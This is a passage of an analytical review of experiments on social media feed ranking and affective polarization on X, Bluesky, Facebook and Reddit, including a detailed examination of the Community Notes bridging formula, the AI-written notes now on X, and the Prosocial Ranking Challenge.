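The day after the experiment, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who had seen more rated it 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Democrats and Republicans responded similarly. Both intervals come close to zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence. The two are more convincing together because opposite treatments had opposite effects, and short surveys inside the feed during the week showed the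 same pattern.

Each shift was about two degrees, or 0.1 SD, while the weekend in Dallas raised ratings of the other party by 13 or 14 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift to at least three years of the long-term rise in American affective polarization, which makes it sound larger than it is. Downranking also made people less angry and sad while they were using the feed, but the difference in emotions was gone by the end-of-study survey. The study doesn't show whether the effect on polarization lasted beyond that survey.

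The researchers found no statistically significant effect on visits, time spent, likes or reposts. But with samples of this size, even a difference large enough to worry a company may not be significant. In the downranking experiment, people liked 4.15% of posts, against 4.96% in the control group, and reposted 0.46%, against 0.74%. If those differences are real, likes fell by about a sixth and reposts by more than a third, which could easily lead a company to cancel the change at launch.

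The study also found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. This doesn't fit the common view that hostility drives engagement. Engagement ranking might therefore promote hostility mainly by promoting political posts, although Milli and colleagues found that it also favored angrier tweets among the political ones.

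### Turning down the loudest accounts on Bluesky

A platform could limit the accounts that dominate the feed instead of scoring posts. The psychologist William Brady and colleagues tested this on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build their own feeds, and published the results in *Nature* in 2026. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), they recruited 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. They randomly assigned each person to an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed, or a "diversified extremity" feed that reduced the influence of extreme users.

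The engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. The researchers wrote the engagement ranking themselves, so they knew exactly what it rewarded, which nobody outside X knew about X's ranking in 2023 or 2024. Their ranking may differ from those used by large platforms.

The diversified feed showed people less outrage and toxic content than the engagement feed did. After the election, users of the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did.

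The two institutional accounts of the study disagree about how the diversified feed worked. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) says it reduced the visibility of accounts that engagement ranking over-amplifies, with no judgment about content. Northwestern University adds that it made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive dialogue more likely. A rule about how visible an account may be is easier to defend as neutral than one about what counts as constructive. If the ranking did reduce toxic posts directly, the drop in toxicity would also be less surprising.

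The experiment's main attitude results were that users of the engagement feed overestimated how much their network disliked the other party and were less accurate about how acceptable their network found toxic posts. Accounts differ on the direction of the error about toxic posts. Kellogg Insight reports that users underestimated others' tolerance of toxicity, perhaps because toxic posts attract so many objections. The engagement feed didn't significantly change what participants posted, liked or shared.

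Correcting a false belief about how much people hate each other comes closer to understanding than raising a feeling-thermometer rating does. But Bluesky's users lean left, so most of them were learning about the views of people on their own side.

### Switching the algorithm off, and on

In the largest experiments, academics working with Meta compared the normal ranking on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological feed during the 2020 US election. The chronological feed changed how much political content people saw, but it had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes. Companion experiments that reduced posts from like-minded sources, or removed reshared posts, also had no detectable effect on attitudes.

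One criticism of the Meta research is that, for part of the study, it compared the chronological feed with an unusual version of Facebook's algorithm. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Facebook made temporary emergency changes after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud, and that these changes reduced the misinformation in people's feeds. A comparison with Facebook's everyday ranking might have produced different results.

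Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* that switching an algorithm off may not undo its earlier effects. In summer 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. About a quarter had already been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could study switches in both directions.

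Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became 0.14 SD more engaged with X, and their opinions on policy and current events moved 0.12 SD in a conservative direction overall. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Republicans and independents seem to have accounted for most of this movement. Switching from the algorithm to the chronological feed changed none of these opinions, even though that comparison had about three times as many participants, which made small effects easier to detect.

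The accounts that people followed help explain the difference. X's algorithm showed more posts from political activists and fewer from news organizations, and people who switched to it started following more conservative activists. The researchers found that, after the experiment, these people's chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off still follows the accounts it introduced. The same thing could have hidden an effect in the Meta experiment, because participants had used Meta's algorithm before the researchers turned it off. Another possible explanation, according to Gauthier and colleagues, is that people who choose a chronological feed may differ in personality from people who don't, and may react differently to the same posts.

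Neither switch changed affective polarization. So X's algorithm changed what some people thought about Trump and Ukraine without making them feel colder toward the other party. A company that checked a new ranking only with a feeling thermometer would miss this kind of change.

### Why the results can differ

The lasting influence of followed accounts could explain why turning an algorithm off doesn't change opinions. It can't explain why Piccardi and colleagues found a change in feelings toward the other party and Gauthier and colleagues didn't, because even turning X's algorithm on didn't change those feelings.

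A better explanation is that the two teams changed different things. Piccardi and colleagues' downranking moved about a tenth of the feed and kept the rest in order, whereas switching to a chronological feed changes more than how many hostile posts people see. In the feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected, news organizations supplied 11% of posts under the algorithm and 27% in chronological order. The share from activists fell from 27% to 22%, and the share from entertainment accounts fell from 52% to 42%. These changes could affect feelings in opposite directions and cancel out.

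A chronological feed also includes every hostile post from the accounts a user follows. If Ruth follows a landlords' group that insults tenants every morning, she will see every insult in her feed. The browser extension would have moved those posts out of sight.

The mock-feed result fits this explanation poorly, because chronological order reduced animosity as much as downranking did. But every participant in that experiment saw posts from the same stock of public Facebook pages, so whom they followed made no difference. On a real platform, a chronological feed shows posts from accounts the user follows, some of which the algorithm may have recommended. The mock experiment shows the effect of no longer ordering a fixed set of posts by engagement, a change that no single setting can make to a real feed.

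The studies also differed in their participants and timing. Piccardi and colleagues accepted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, which excluded about a quarter of those they screened. They ran the treatment for a week in the summer of an election year and surveyed participants one day after it ended. Gauthier and colleagues recruited a broader group of active users and surveyed them after seven weeks.

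Chance is a less likely explanation for the difference, because Gauthier and colleagues' results imply that an effect on polarization much larger than 0.04 SD in either direction is improbable, while Piccardi and colleagues found an effect of about 0.1 SD. But the two studies measured polarization slightly differently. Gauthier and colleagues combined feelings toward the parties with party loyalty, which seldom changes in a few weeks, so their measure could have missed a small change in feelings alone. A later trial is better suited to showing whether such effects last, because it tested alternative rankings for six months on three platforms.

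All of these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else kept posting as before, so they couldn't measure the effects of changing a platform's ranking for everybody. In that case, people would start to write different things, and each user's clicks would affect what others saw.

D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, built a small system to study the second of these effects. Participants clicked on a news story from a ranked list and could then "highlight" it, which stood for liking or sharing. In the model behind the list, each click raises a story's popularity by

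$$\Delta p = \begin{cases} 1 + \eta h & \text{in the ranking for the user's own political group} \\ (1-\lambda)(1+\eta h) & \text{in the rankings for the other groups} \end{cases}$$

Here *h* is 1 if the user highlights the story and 0 if not, *η* is the extra reward for highlighting, and *λ* is the degree of personalization. The groups are left, center and right. When *η* is 100, a click with a highlight counts as much as 101 clicks without one. When *λ* is 1, people on the left see a ranking that ignores the choices of people in the center and on the right.

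People with extreme views highlight stories more often than moderates do. When the ranking strongly rewards highlighting (a large *η*), their favorite stories rise to the top of their side's list, where moderates on that side see them first and click on them more. The researchers tested this by showing some participants a list with strong personalization and a strong reward for highlighting, and others a list with neither. Participants chose more extreme stories under the engagement-driven ranking, and the choices of left and right were further apart. Because the experiment combined both features, only the simulations can separate their effects. The experiment also measured which stories people clicked on, not what they came to believe.

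## Community Notes: agreement across opposing raters

Bridging-based ranking promotes content that people in opposing political camps both value, whereas the engagement-driven ranking that D'Ignazi and colleagues tested promoted whatever was popular within one camp. The researcher Aviv Ovadya proposed bridging-based ranking under that name in 2022. Ash Center's *Bridging-Based Ranking*, a summary of the proposal, argues that a chronological feed does not fix divisive incentives, because it rewards whoever posts most.

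Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, define the goal as more mutual understanding and trust across divides. They want to make conflict more productive, not remove it. They look for signals that could serve as proxies for understanding. They doubt that just showing people posts from the other side will work, since some research suggests that it makes relations worse. A more promising signal is what they call diverse approval, when people who usually disagree respond well to the same item, even if they still disagree about its substance.

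Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge that this signal can reward pictures of puppies, as well as a prejudice that left and right share against a minority. It is also not obvious how to check whether a bridging system has worked. They cite an intervention that reduced animosity between parties but increased support for partisan violence.

Community Notes on X is the largest use of diverse approval so far. It applies the idea to short factual notes, whereas the Prosocial Ranking Challenge later tried bridging on whole feeds, including posts on controversial topics.

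### From ratings to a displayed note

Twitter started Community Notes in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. Volunteer contributors write notes on posts they consider misleading, and other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). At first, a note needed 84% of its raters to find it helpful. One side could reach 84% alone if enough of its members rated the note, so in early 2022 Twitter switched to a formula that considers who agrees with whom.

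Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the formula, which they developed at Twitter. It predicts the rating that rater *u* will give note *n*:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here *μ* is a global average, *i<sub>u</sub>* is the rater's leniency, and *i<sub>n</sub>* is the note's helpfulness. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint, *f<sub>u</sub>*, by the note's viewpoint, *f<sub>n</sub>*. Both are positions on a single line with zero in the middle. The product raises the predicted rating when the rater and the note are on the same side of zero, and lowers it when they are on opposite sides.

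Contributors never state their politics. The system works out all these numbers from the ratings, by finding the values that minimize

$$\sum_{r_{un}} (r_{un} - \hat{r}_{un})^2 + 0.15\,(i_u^2 + i_n^2 + \mu^2) + 0.03\,(f_u^2 + f_n^2)$$

The first part measures how far the predictions are from the real ratings. The rest, called regularization, penalizes large values so that a few ratings don't have too much influence. A note appears publicly if its helpfulness is at least 0.40. In the 2022 version, a score of −0.08 or lower marked a note as not helpful, and notes with scores in between needed more ratings.

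Suppose a post says that rents fell in every city that capped them. Note A calls the claim tenant propaganda. Note B names two cities where rents rose and links to the figures. Contributors who usually side with landlords have a viewpoint of +1, and those who usually side with tenants have −1. For simplicity, the global average and a contributor's leniency add up to 0.5 for everyone, and the example leaves out the penalties.

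| | Three +1 raters | One −1 rater | Helpfulness | Note's viewpoint | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | No |
| Note B | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |

Note A's ratings require 0.5 + *i<sub>n</sub>* + *f<sub>n</sub>* = 1 and 0.5 + *i<sub>n</sub>* − *f<sub>n</sub>* = 0. The only solution is a helpfulness (*i<sub>n</sub>*) of 0 and a viewpoint (*f<sub>n</sub>*) of 0.5. Three quarters of the raters liked the note, but its viewpoint accounts for all of their support. If 99 landlord-side raters favored the note and one tenant-side rater opposed it, its 99% approval would be more than enough under the old rule, but its helpfulness would still be 0.

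The penalties matter when only one side has rated a note. If the tenant-side rater doesn't rate Note A, any helpfulness and viewpoint values that add up to 0.5 fit the remaining ratings equally well. Because the penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoint, the system attributes most of the support to viewpoint. Helpfulness is then about 0.08, and the note stays hidden.

### Effects on belief and sharing

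Wojcik and colleagues tested the notes by showing Twitter users potentially misleading tweets with or without a note. In December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by the new type of formula were 41% less likely to agree with the tweet than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the 84% rule, the reduction was 22%. The team used that survey to pick the formula, so the 41% result may be partly due to luck. The safer estimate is 26%, from a second survey in April 2022 that used new notes. That reduction didn't differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

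Twitter also ran a randomized test during ordinary use. People who saw notes on posts were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet them than people who saw the same posts without notes.

Later research on public data also found large effects. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, cite a study in which reposts dropped by 46% after a note appeared. In another study, notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post.

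### How few notes appear, and how late

Most notes never reach the public. Contributors had written 1.85 million notes by January 2025, according to *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). Of these, 7.9% were rated helpful, 4.0% were rated not helpful, and 88.1% had no verdict. Notes stay undecided because raters disagree, but also because too few people rate them. Miller and colleagues report that 54% of undecided notes have fewer than ten ratings, which is in effect the minimum for display.

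The notes that do appear tend to arrive late. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) cites an average delay of 26 hours after the post, while the half-life of reposts on X is about six hours. If reposting keeps halving at that rate, about 95% of a post's reposts have already happened by hour 26. A 46% cut in the remaining 5% would reduce the total by little more than 2%. This is a rough estimate, because some notes arrive much sooner than average and some posts keep spreading for days. But it shows how a note can greatly reduce reposts once it appears and still have little effect on the total spread of a typical misleading post.

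eNCA's *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard, which rates the credibility of news sites, found notes on only 13 of the posts it had identified as spreading false election claims around the 2026 midterm elections. The other 93.1% had none, including at least four posts by X's owner, Elon Musk. These figures don't distinguish posts for which nobody had written a note from those whose notes had failed to win support from both sides.

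### Did the formula change how contributors rate?

When Twitter switched formulas, it told contributors in a banner that majority support was no longer enough. To see whether contributors behaved differently afterward, Bertani and colleagues compared ratings from July 2021 to February 2022, before the switch, with ratings from March to September 2022.

For each period, the researchers built a network linking raters to the authors whose notes they had mostly praised or mostly criticized. They then searched for the division into two camps that best fitted a simple pattern, with praise inside each camp and criticism between them. Some links always break the pattern, as when Ruth praises a note by a tenants' campaigner. The researchers compared the number of such misfits, *L*<sub>obs</sub>, with the average number after they had shuffled praise and criticism at random, *L*<sub>null</sub>:

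$$\text{alignment} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{obs}}}{L_{\text{null}}}$$

Alignment fell from 0.740 before the switch to 0.649 afterward, which means misfits rose from 26 to about 35 for every 100 in the shuffled networks. Contributors had become harder to sort into two camps. They had also become more critical, as the share of negative links rose from 32% to 39%.

Bertani and colleagues suggest that the extra criticism may arise because contributors earn standing in the system by giving ratings that match the final verdict. Pointing out a flaw in a note takes less work than confirming that its sources support it. It is unclear whether the notes improved. Outside evaluators gave higher scores to a sample from the later period, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.155).

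The study can't show that the formula caused any of these changes, because Twitter switched everyone at once, leaving no comparison group on the old formula. The number of raters also doubled between the periods, from 6,155 to 12,813. The pattern held when the researchers looked only at people who had been active in both periods, so newcomers can't be the whole explanation. But that check doesn't rule out the effects of events that affected everyone. Twitter announced the new formula as part of an expansion of the pilot, and made the switch on February 28, 2022, four days after Russia invaded Ukraine. If the war divided contributors along different lines than usual, alignment could have fallen under either formula.

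### Disagreements that don't fit on one line

Some evidence suggests that Ukraine does cut across the usual camps. The formula puts every rater and note on a single line. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) tested whether one line is enough by refitting the basic formula to 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes, with a second viewpoint for each rater and note. On ratings the model hadn't seen, the second viewpoint reduced prediction error by 6%, while a third reduced it by only 0.3%.

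The first line corresponds to left and right. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the second as trust in institutions, because notes about COVID-19 and Ukraine lie furthest along it. This is plausible given the topics, but they did not measure raters' trust directly.

A note that corrects a vaccine rumor by citing a health agency might divide raters by whether they trust the agency, even if the left and right rate it similarly. Among notes with little political division and at least 100 ratings, Andreou and Sirivianos found that X had published 71.5% of those that divided raters least along a second, non-political line and 11.7% of those that divided them most.

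Adding a second viewpoint would not get the hidden notes shown, because their helpfulness scores would still fall below the 0.40 threshold. But the one-line version loses the information that a particular group of raters, drawn from left and right, supports the note. X would have to decide whether to require agreement across both lines, which would hide more notes, or accept agreement across either, which would show more.

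### The most divided topics

Wojcik and colleagues warned in 2022 that the formula might struggle with contentious politics, and that in an extreme case it would be good only at picking notes on trivial topics. At the time, they were still seeing good notes on contentious subjects. Andreou and Sirivianos's figures from June 2026 show a steep gradient:

| Topic of note | Share published |
|---|---|
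| Scams and fraud | 27.2% |
| Guns | 11.3% |
| COVID-19 and vaccines | 9.0% |
| Elections | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% |
| All notes | 10.85% |

A low rate may not be a fault, since divisive subjects probably attract more notes that are really opinions, which the formula is meant to hide. But Andreou and Sirivianos also cite a study of 13 countries that found too few notes on polarizing posts around recent elections. Raters on opposing sides will struggle to agree on a correction to an election rumor that one side wants to believe.

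X's reward system may make this worse. New contributors can't write notes until they earn enough "Rating Impact," a score that rises when their ratings match the eventual verdict. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) found that after X introduced this score, notes on controversial subjects were less likely to reach helpful status than notes on other subjects. The paper argues that the system pushes raters with minority views toward the majority. If so, the reward system produces some of the agreement that the formula detects. The finding comes from another before-and-after comparison, though, so other changes at X may have contributed.

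### Faked agreement

The formula infers raters' viewpoints from their past ratings, so raters can misrepresent their viewpoints by rating insincerely. Selvam and colleagues, from Stanford and X, used past data to simulate coordinated manipulation. They found that fewer than ten ratings could push up to 10.7% of the notes that scored below the median over the display threshold, but none of the notes that raters had clearly rejected.

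The simulation covered only the core formula, without X's other checks against coordinated rating. It also left out the ordinary contributors who could vote down a bad note once it appeared. So it measures a weakness in the method, but doesn't measure how often anyone has exploited it.

In response, X now recalculates each note's score using only ratings from contributors it asked to rate the note. If that score differs too much from the one based on all ratings, X doesn't show the note. A group that targets a note can't choose whom X asks to rate it.

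### Other platforms, and notes written by AI

Meta, TikTok and YouTube have adopted versions of the system. Meta ended its professional fact-checking program in the United States in 2025. In September 2026 it began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries as a step toward ending professional fact-checking there too, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026). The Buenos Aires Times also reports that a year earlier, Meta's contributors had written 15,000 notes, about 6% of which had appeared.

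Meta now says that notes outnumber the fact-checks it used to get, but the notes don't cover the same posts. Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* looked at posts that the news agency AFP had fact-checked in the United States. Only 3.0% of those on Instagram had a note, compared with 20.5% on X. Meta's Oversight Board, which the company funds to review its moderation decisions, warned in March 2026 that notes were not an adequate replacement for fact-checkers outside the United States, particularly in polarized countries and during tense elections. The board did not evaluate how well notes work in the United States.

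On X, the bigger change is in who writes the notes. Since September 2025, outsiders have been able to connect AI systems that propose notes, though human contributors still do all the rating that decides which ones appear. X's own Community Writer, the most productive AI writer, wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones in June 2026, Miller and colleagues report. When it and another writer both proposed a note on the same post, it was first 60% of the time. The number of notes shown to the public each day has risen by 86% since AI writers arrived. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes another feature, which lets X's language model Grok draft a note and then revise it in response to contributors' ratings and suggestions.

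The Community Writer makes diverse approval a training objective for a language model. X trained one of its models on data about which notes people had found helpful. Other components predict which posts are likely to get a successful note, discard weak drafts, and delete proposals that get poor early ratings. This saves volunteers a lot of effort, since the Community Writer produces more than half of the displayed notes with only 22% of all ratings. But software that selects for likely agreement may avoid subjects where agreement is rare, and notes on those subjects are already the least likely to appear. Human writers fill some of the gap. No AI system had proposed a note on 30% of the posts with a displayed note.

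The interface is open to anyone, but outsiders write few of the notes. DiResta (2026) points out in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the system. X's volunteers still decide which notes appear, but the company now has much more influence over which notes they choose from.

### Agreeing on a note and understanding an opponent

Suppose Ruth and a tenants' campaigner both rate Note B helpful. They agree that a claim about rents was false and that the note corrects it fairly. This is useful, because two people who can't agree on what happened to rents will struggle to discuss a cap. But Ruth hasn't learned that tenants fear sudden increases more than high rents, and the campaigner hasn't learned why owners might sell. Much of the agreement on X has even less to do with politics. Andreou and Sirivianos compared the wording of published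 notes and found that words such as "scam," "giveaway" and "airdrop" were most typical of notes near the middle of the political line.

Readers can also accept a correction without rethinking much. In the April 2022 survey, notes made people less likely to agree with a tweet's claim but did not significantly change how accurate they thought the tweet was. Wojcik and colleagues suspect many readers accepted that the specific claim was wrong but still felt the tweet expressed a larger truth. For example, someone who sees a false figure about rents corrected may still believe that landlords are greedy.

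Neither Wojcik and colleagues nor Bertani and colleagues asked people how they felt about the other side or tested whether they could describe its reasons. A contributor can rate hundreds of notes without talking to anyone on the other side. Contributors' work most resembles that of the advisory committee in a Deliberative Poll, which checks the briefing before the participants meet, except that on X no meeting follows.

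## The Prosocial Ranking Challenge: five alternative feeds

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of ranking whole feeds, rather than notes on single posts. Their field experiment ran all five at the same time on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included a US presidential election and inauguration. Affective polarization fell, but by so little that the result depends a good deal on how one interprets the statistics.

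### How the extension rebuilt a feed

The researchers used a browser extension much like the one Piccardi and colleagues had built for X. It sent the first 50 or so posts on each of the three sites to a server, which could reorder them, remove some or add others. The control group's posts were also sent to the server and came back unchanged after the same half-second delay, so a slower page can't explain any difference between the groups. Ads and posts without text stayed where they were. The extension changed nothing for at least 14 days after sign-up, so the researchers could record each person's normal use.

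More than 250,000 people started the screening survey, but only 17,095 installed the extension, and 9,386 kept it for at least a week and were included in the analysis. About 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five rankings or to the control group, and surveyed everyone at sign-up, just before the election and just before the inauguration in January.

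By the January survey, participants had been using their new feeds for about three or four months, less than the six months the study lasted. Two of the rankings started on September 6. The other three started in early October on X and Reddit, and on October 21 on Facebook.

### What each ranking did

The team picked two rankings itself and chose three through a competition judged by academics.

| Ranking | What it changed |
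|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved constructive posts and comments up |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Moved constructive posts and comments up and hostile ones down |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that contradict stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that both parties should find worthwhile |
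| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15% of the feed |

The two "Uprank" rankings use classifiers from Jigsaw, a unit of Google that helped fund their part of the study. Each classifier scores a post from 0 to 1 on one quality. Uprank Bridging orders posts by the average of six scores:

$$B = \tfrac{1}{6}(\text{reasoning} + \text{personal story} + \text{affinity} + \text{compassion} + \text{respect} + \text{curiosity})$$

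The other version subtracts penalties from *B*:

$$\begin{aligned} S = B &- \tfrac{1}{6}(\text{fearmongering} + \text{stereotyping}) \\ &- \tfrac{1}{18}(\text{scapegoating} + \text{moral outrage} + \text{alienation}) \\ &- \tfrac{1}{8}(\text{toxicity} + \text{identity attack} + \text{insult} + \text{threat}) \end{aligned}$$

Suppose a tenant's furious account of her eviction scores 0.9 for personal story, 0.9 for moral outrage and zero for everything else. The post gains 0.15 for the story and loses only 0.05 for the outrage. If she also calls her landlord a parasite, and the post scores 0.8 for both insult and toxicity, it loses another 0.20 and ends up below zero. This scoring is more lenient toward angry testimony than the instructions Jia and colleagues wrote, which penalized emotion as such. Either formula moved the average post by about 30% of the length of the list, or 15 places in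 a list of 50.

Challenging Stereotypes used GPT-4o to search for "ideologically surprising" posts, such as a report that Texas produces more solar energy than California. It also used each person's survey answers to find posts they would probably disagree with from sources they usually agreed with, and the reverse. Add News drew half its posts from moderate outlets and a quarter each from the left and right, then matched them to topics already in the user's feed.

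Diverse Approval comes closest in spirit to Community Notes, but it relies on predicted approval instead of ratings from Democrats and Republicans. A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, estimated on a scale of 1 to 5 how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average member of each party would find a post. Posts that scored at least 3 for both parties qualified. The team did not systematically check these estimates against the opinions of real partisans, so a weak result for this ranking could mean that cross-party approval is a poor objective for a feed or that the model's estimates were wrong.

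### Polarization and understanding

The researchers measured affective polarization with an index of feeling thermometers and questions about how comfortable people would be having friends in each party. Across all five rankings, the index fell by 0.027 SD compared with the control group. That would take a person from being less polarized than 50% of untreated people to less polarized than 51%.

On the thermometer alone, the gap between the two parties' ratings averaged about 40 degrees and shrank by 1.5 degrees, or less than 4%. Stray and colleagues equate this to undoing two and a half years of the long-term rise in American polarization.

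About half of the change in the index came from people feeling less warm toward their own party, and the other half from feeling warmer toward the opposing one. Neither change is statistically significant by itself. Stray and colleagues call the result similar to the 2.1-degree effect that Piccardi and colleagues found on X, but the X experiment measured only feelings toward the opposing party. The comparable effect here is probably smaller than 1.5 degrees.

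The table gives each ranking's effects on polarization and user experience in standard deviations, and on time in minutes per day. An asterisk marks a difference from the control group with *p* below 0.05.

| Ranking | Polarization | User experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
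| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

Add News worked about as well as either Uprank ranking without removing or downranking anything, and the difference between the two Uprank rankings is not statistically significant. These results don't establish that moving good posts up does nothing unless a platform also moves bad ones down. Prosocial Design Network's *Upranking Civility*, an entry in a library of design ideas for online platforms, draws roughly that conclusion from the Uprank Bridging result, though it stresses that the evidence is a single null result.

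Participants' trust in people in general also rose, by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. In the published question, 0 means "Most people can be trusted" and 100 means "You can't be too careful," so a higher number means less trust unless the researchers reversed the scale. They presumably did, since they describe the change as a gain in trust, but they don't say so.

The researchers found no significant effect on well-being, on support for partisan violence, or on how much violence people thought the other side would support. News knowledge didn't improve either, even among people whose feeds contained extra news. Among participants who weren't Democrats, scores on the news quiz fell by 0.15 SD, but this is one of many subgroup comparisons, so it may be due to chance.

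The null result on empathy matters most for a feed meant to encourage deliberation. The survey asked people whether they found it difficult to see things from the other party's point of view, and whether they thought it important to try. The estimated effect was 0.012 SD, and the margin of error makes an improvement much above 0.07 SD unlikely. These questions rely on people to assess themselves, and someone like Ruth might learn her opponents' reasons without changing her answers. Still, nothing in the results suggests that any ranking helped people understand each other, though the rankings may have made them dislike each other slightly less.

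### Ten outcomes and many dropouts

The preregistration, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), lists ten primary outcomes. If none of the rankings had any effect, ten independent tests at the usual 0.05 threshold would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.005. The polarization estimate and its standard error (0.027 and 0.012) imply a *p*-value of about 0.024, so the main result doesn't meet that threshold. It also fails a less strict correction that limits the share of false positives among the findings, which would require a *p*-value of about 0.01 here. Stray and colleagues report no correction of either kind.

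The researchers could have justified not correcting by naming polarization as their one main outcome, since four of the five rankings aimed specifically at it, but the preregistration gives it no priority over the other nine outcomes. They also note that the estimates for all five rankings point the same way. This agreement offers limited reassurance because the rankings share one control group. If the controls happened to become a little more polarized for some other reason, all five rankings would appear to reduce polarization.

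Other experiments make a small effect more believable. Besides the study by Piccardi and colleagues, Stray and colleagues cite one by Levy in which subscribing to news outlets from the other side on Facebook reduced polarization by about one degree. So the 0.027 SD effect is probably not pure noise, but the Challenge by itself is weak evidence.

Dropout is the other worry. Beknazar-Yuzbashev planned for about 15,000 people at the start and at most 12,000 at the end, but only 3,739 completed the January survey. Most people who removed the extension in the first week can't have done so because of the new rankings, since nobody's feed had changed yet. Later dropout is more worrying because if the rankings annoyed the most partisan users and they stopped answering surveys, the people who remained would look less polarized even if nobody had changed their mind.

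The researchers found no sign of this. Treated and control participants answered a later survey at nearly identical rates, and people's initial characteristics were equally good predictors of who would answer in both groups. Dropout therefore probably didn't create the effect. It did make the polarization estimate less precise, because someone who answers only the first survey can't show a change. Only 53% of the 9,386 participants answered a later one, so the estimate rests on about 5,000 people. These people are also unusual in being willing to keep a researcher's software on their computers for months in return for a few dollars.

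### Feeds that people liked a little less

The clearest survey result was that treated participants reported worse experiences on the platforms than the control group, by 0.038 SD. The *p*-value was about 0.002, which would still be significant after correcting for ten outcomes. The researchers had asked whether people had recently had a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, been upset by something, or seen content they considered bad for the world.

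Add News and Challenging Stereotypes produced most of the decline. Both added posts from accounts users didn't follow, and Challenging Stereotypes also removed posts to make room. Stray and colleagues suggest that users lost content they valued, and that news is often unpleasant to read. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* adds that the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team had no real cycle of user testing, as a company would before launching a feed. The Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic feed reduced polarization by about as much as Add News and had no significant effect on user experience. It looks like the best of the five, if the differences between them are real.

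### Did engagement survive?

The paper's subtitle refers to reducing polarization "without Sacrificing Engagement." In the pooled figures, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, 0.20 fewer on Reddit and 0.32 more on X. These changes are small because people didn't use the sites much on their computers, averaging roughly five and a half minutes a day on Facebook, three on X and just under two on Reddit. Time spent fell by about 7% on Facebook and 11% on Reddit, and rose by about 11% on X. The researchers say they don't know why X differed.

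It is also odd that the pooled figures almost exactly match those for the two Uprank rankings combined. A simple average of all five rankings would be −0.29 on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and only +0.13 on X. The statistical model compares people by date and by time since their treatment started, and the control group is counted as starting in September, with the Uprank rankings. The three October rankings may therefore have had no matching controls in the pooled analysis.

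Diverse Approval did not fit the pattern. It cut time on X by about a sixth and had the smallest estimated effect on polarization of the five feeds. A company that relied only on the headline result and built a feed on predicted cross-party approval could lose users' time without any measurable benefit.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev defined the primary measure of use as time summed across all three platforms. By that measure, people spent 0.19 fewer minutes a day, a drop of about 2% that isn't significant at the 0.05 level. Total use barely changed, which seems to be the basis for the subtitle. But no company owns all three platforms. Facebook would see a 7% drop, about a third of what it lost in the 2020 test of a chronological feed, and wouldn't benefit from the extra minutes on X. The result shows that X's ranking wasn't maximizing the time these people spent there, while Facebook's seems to have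 been closer to doing so.

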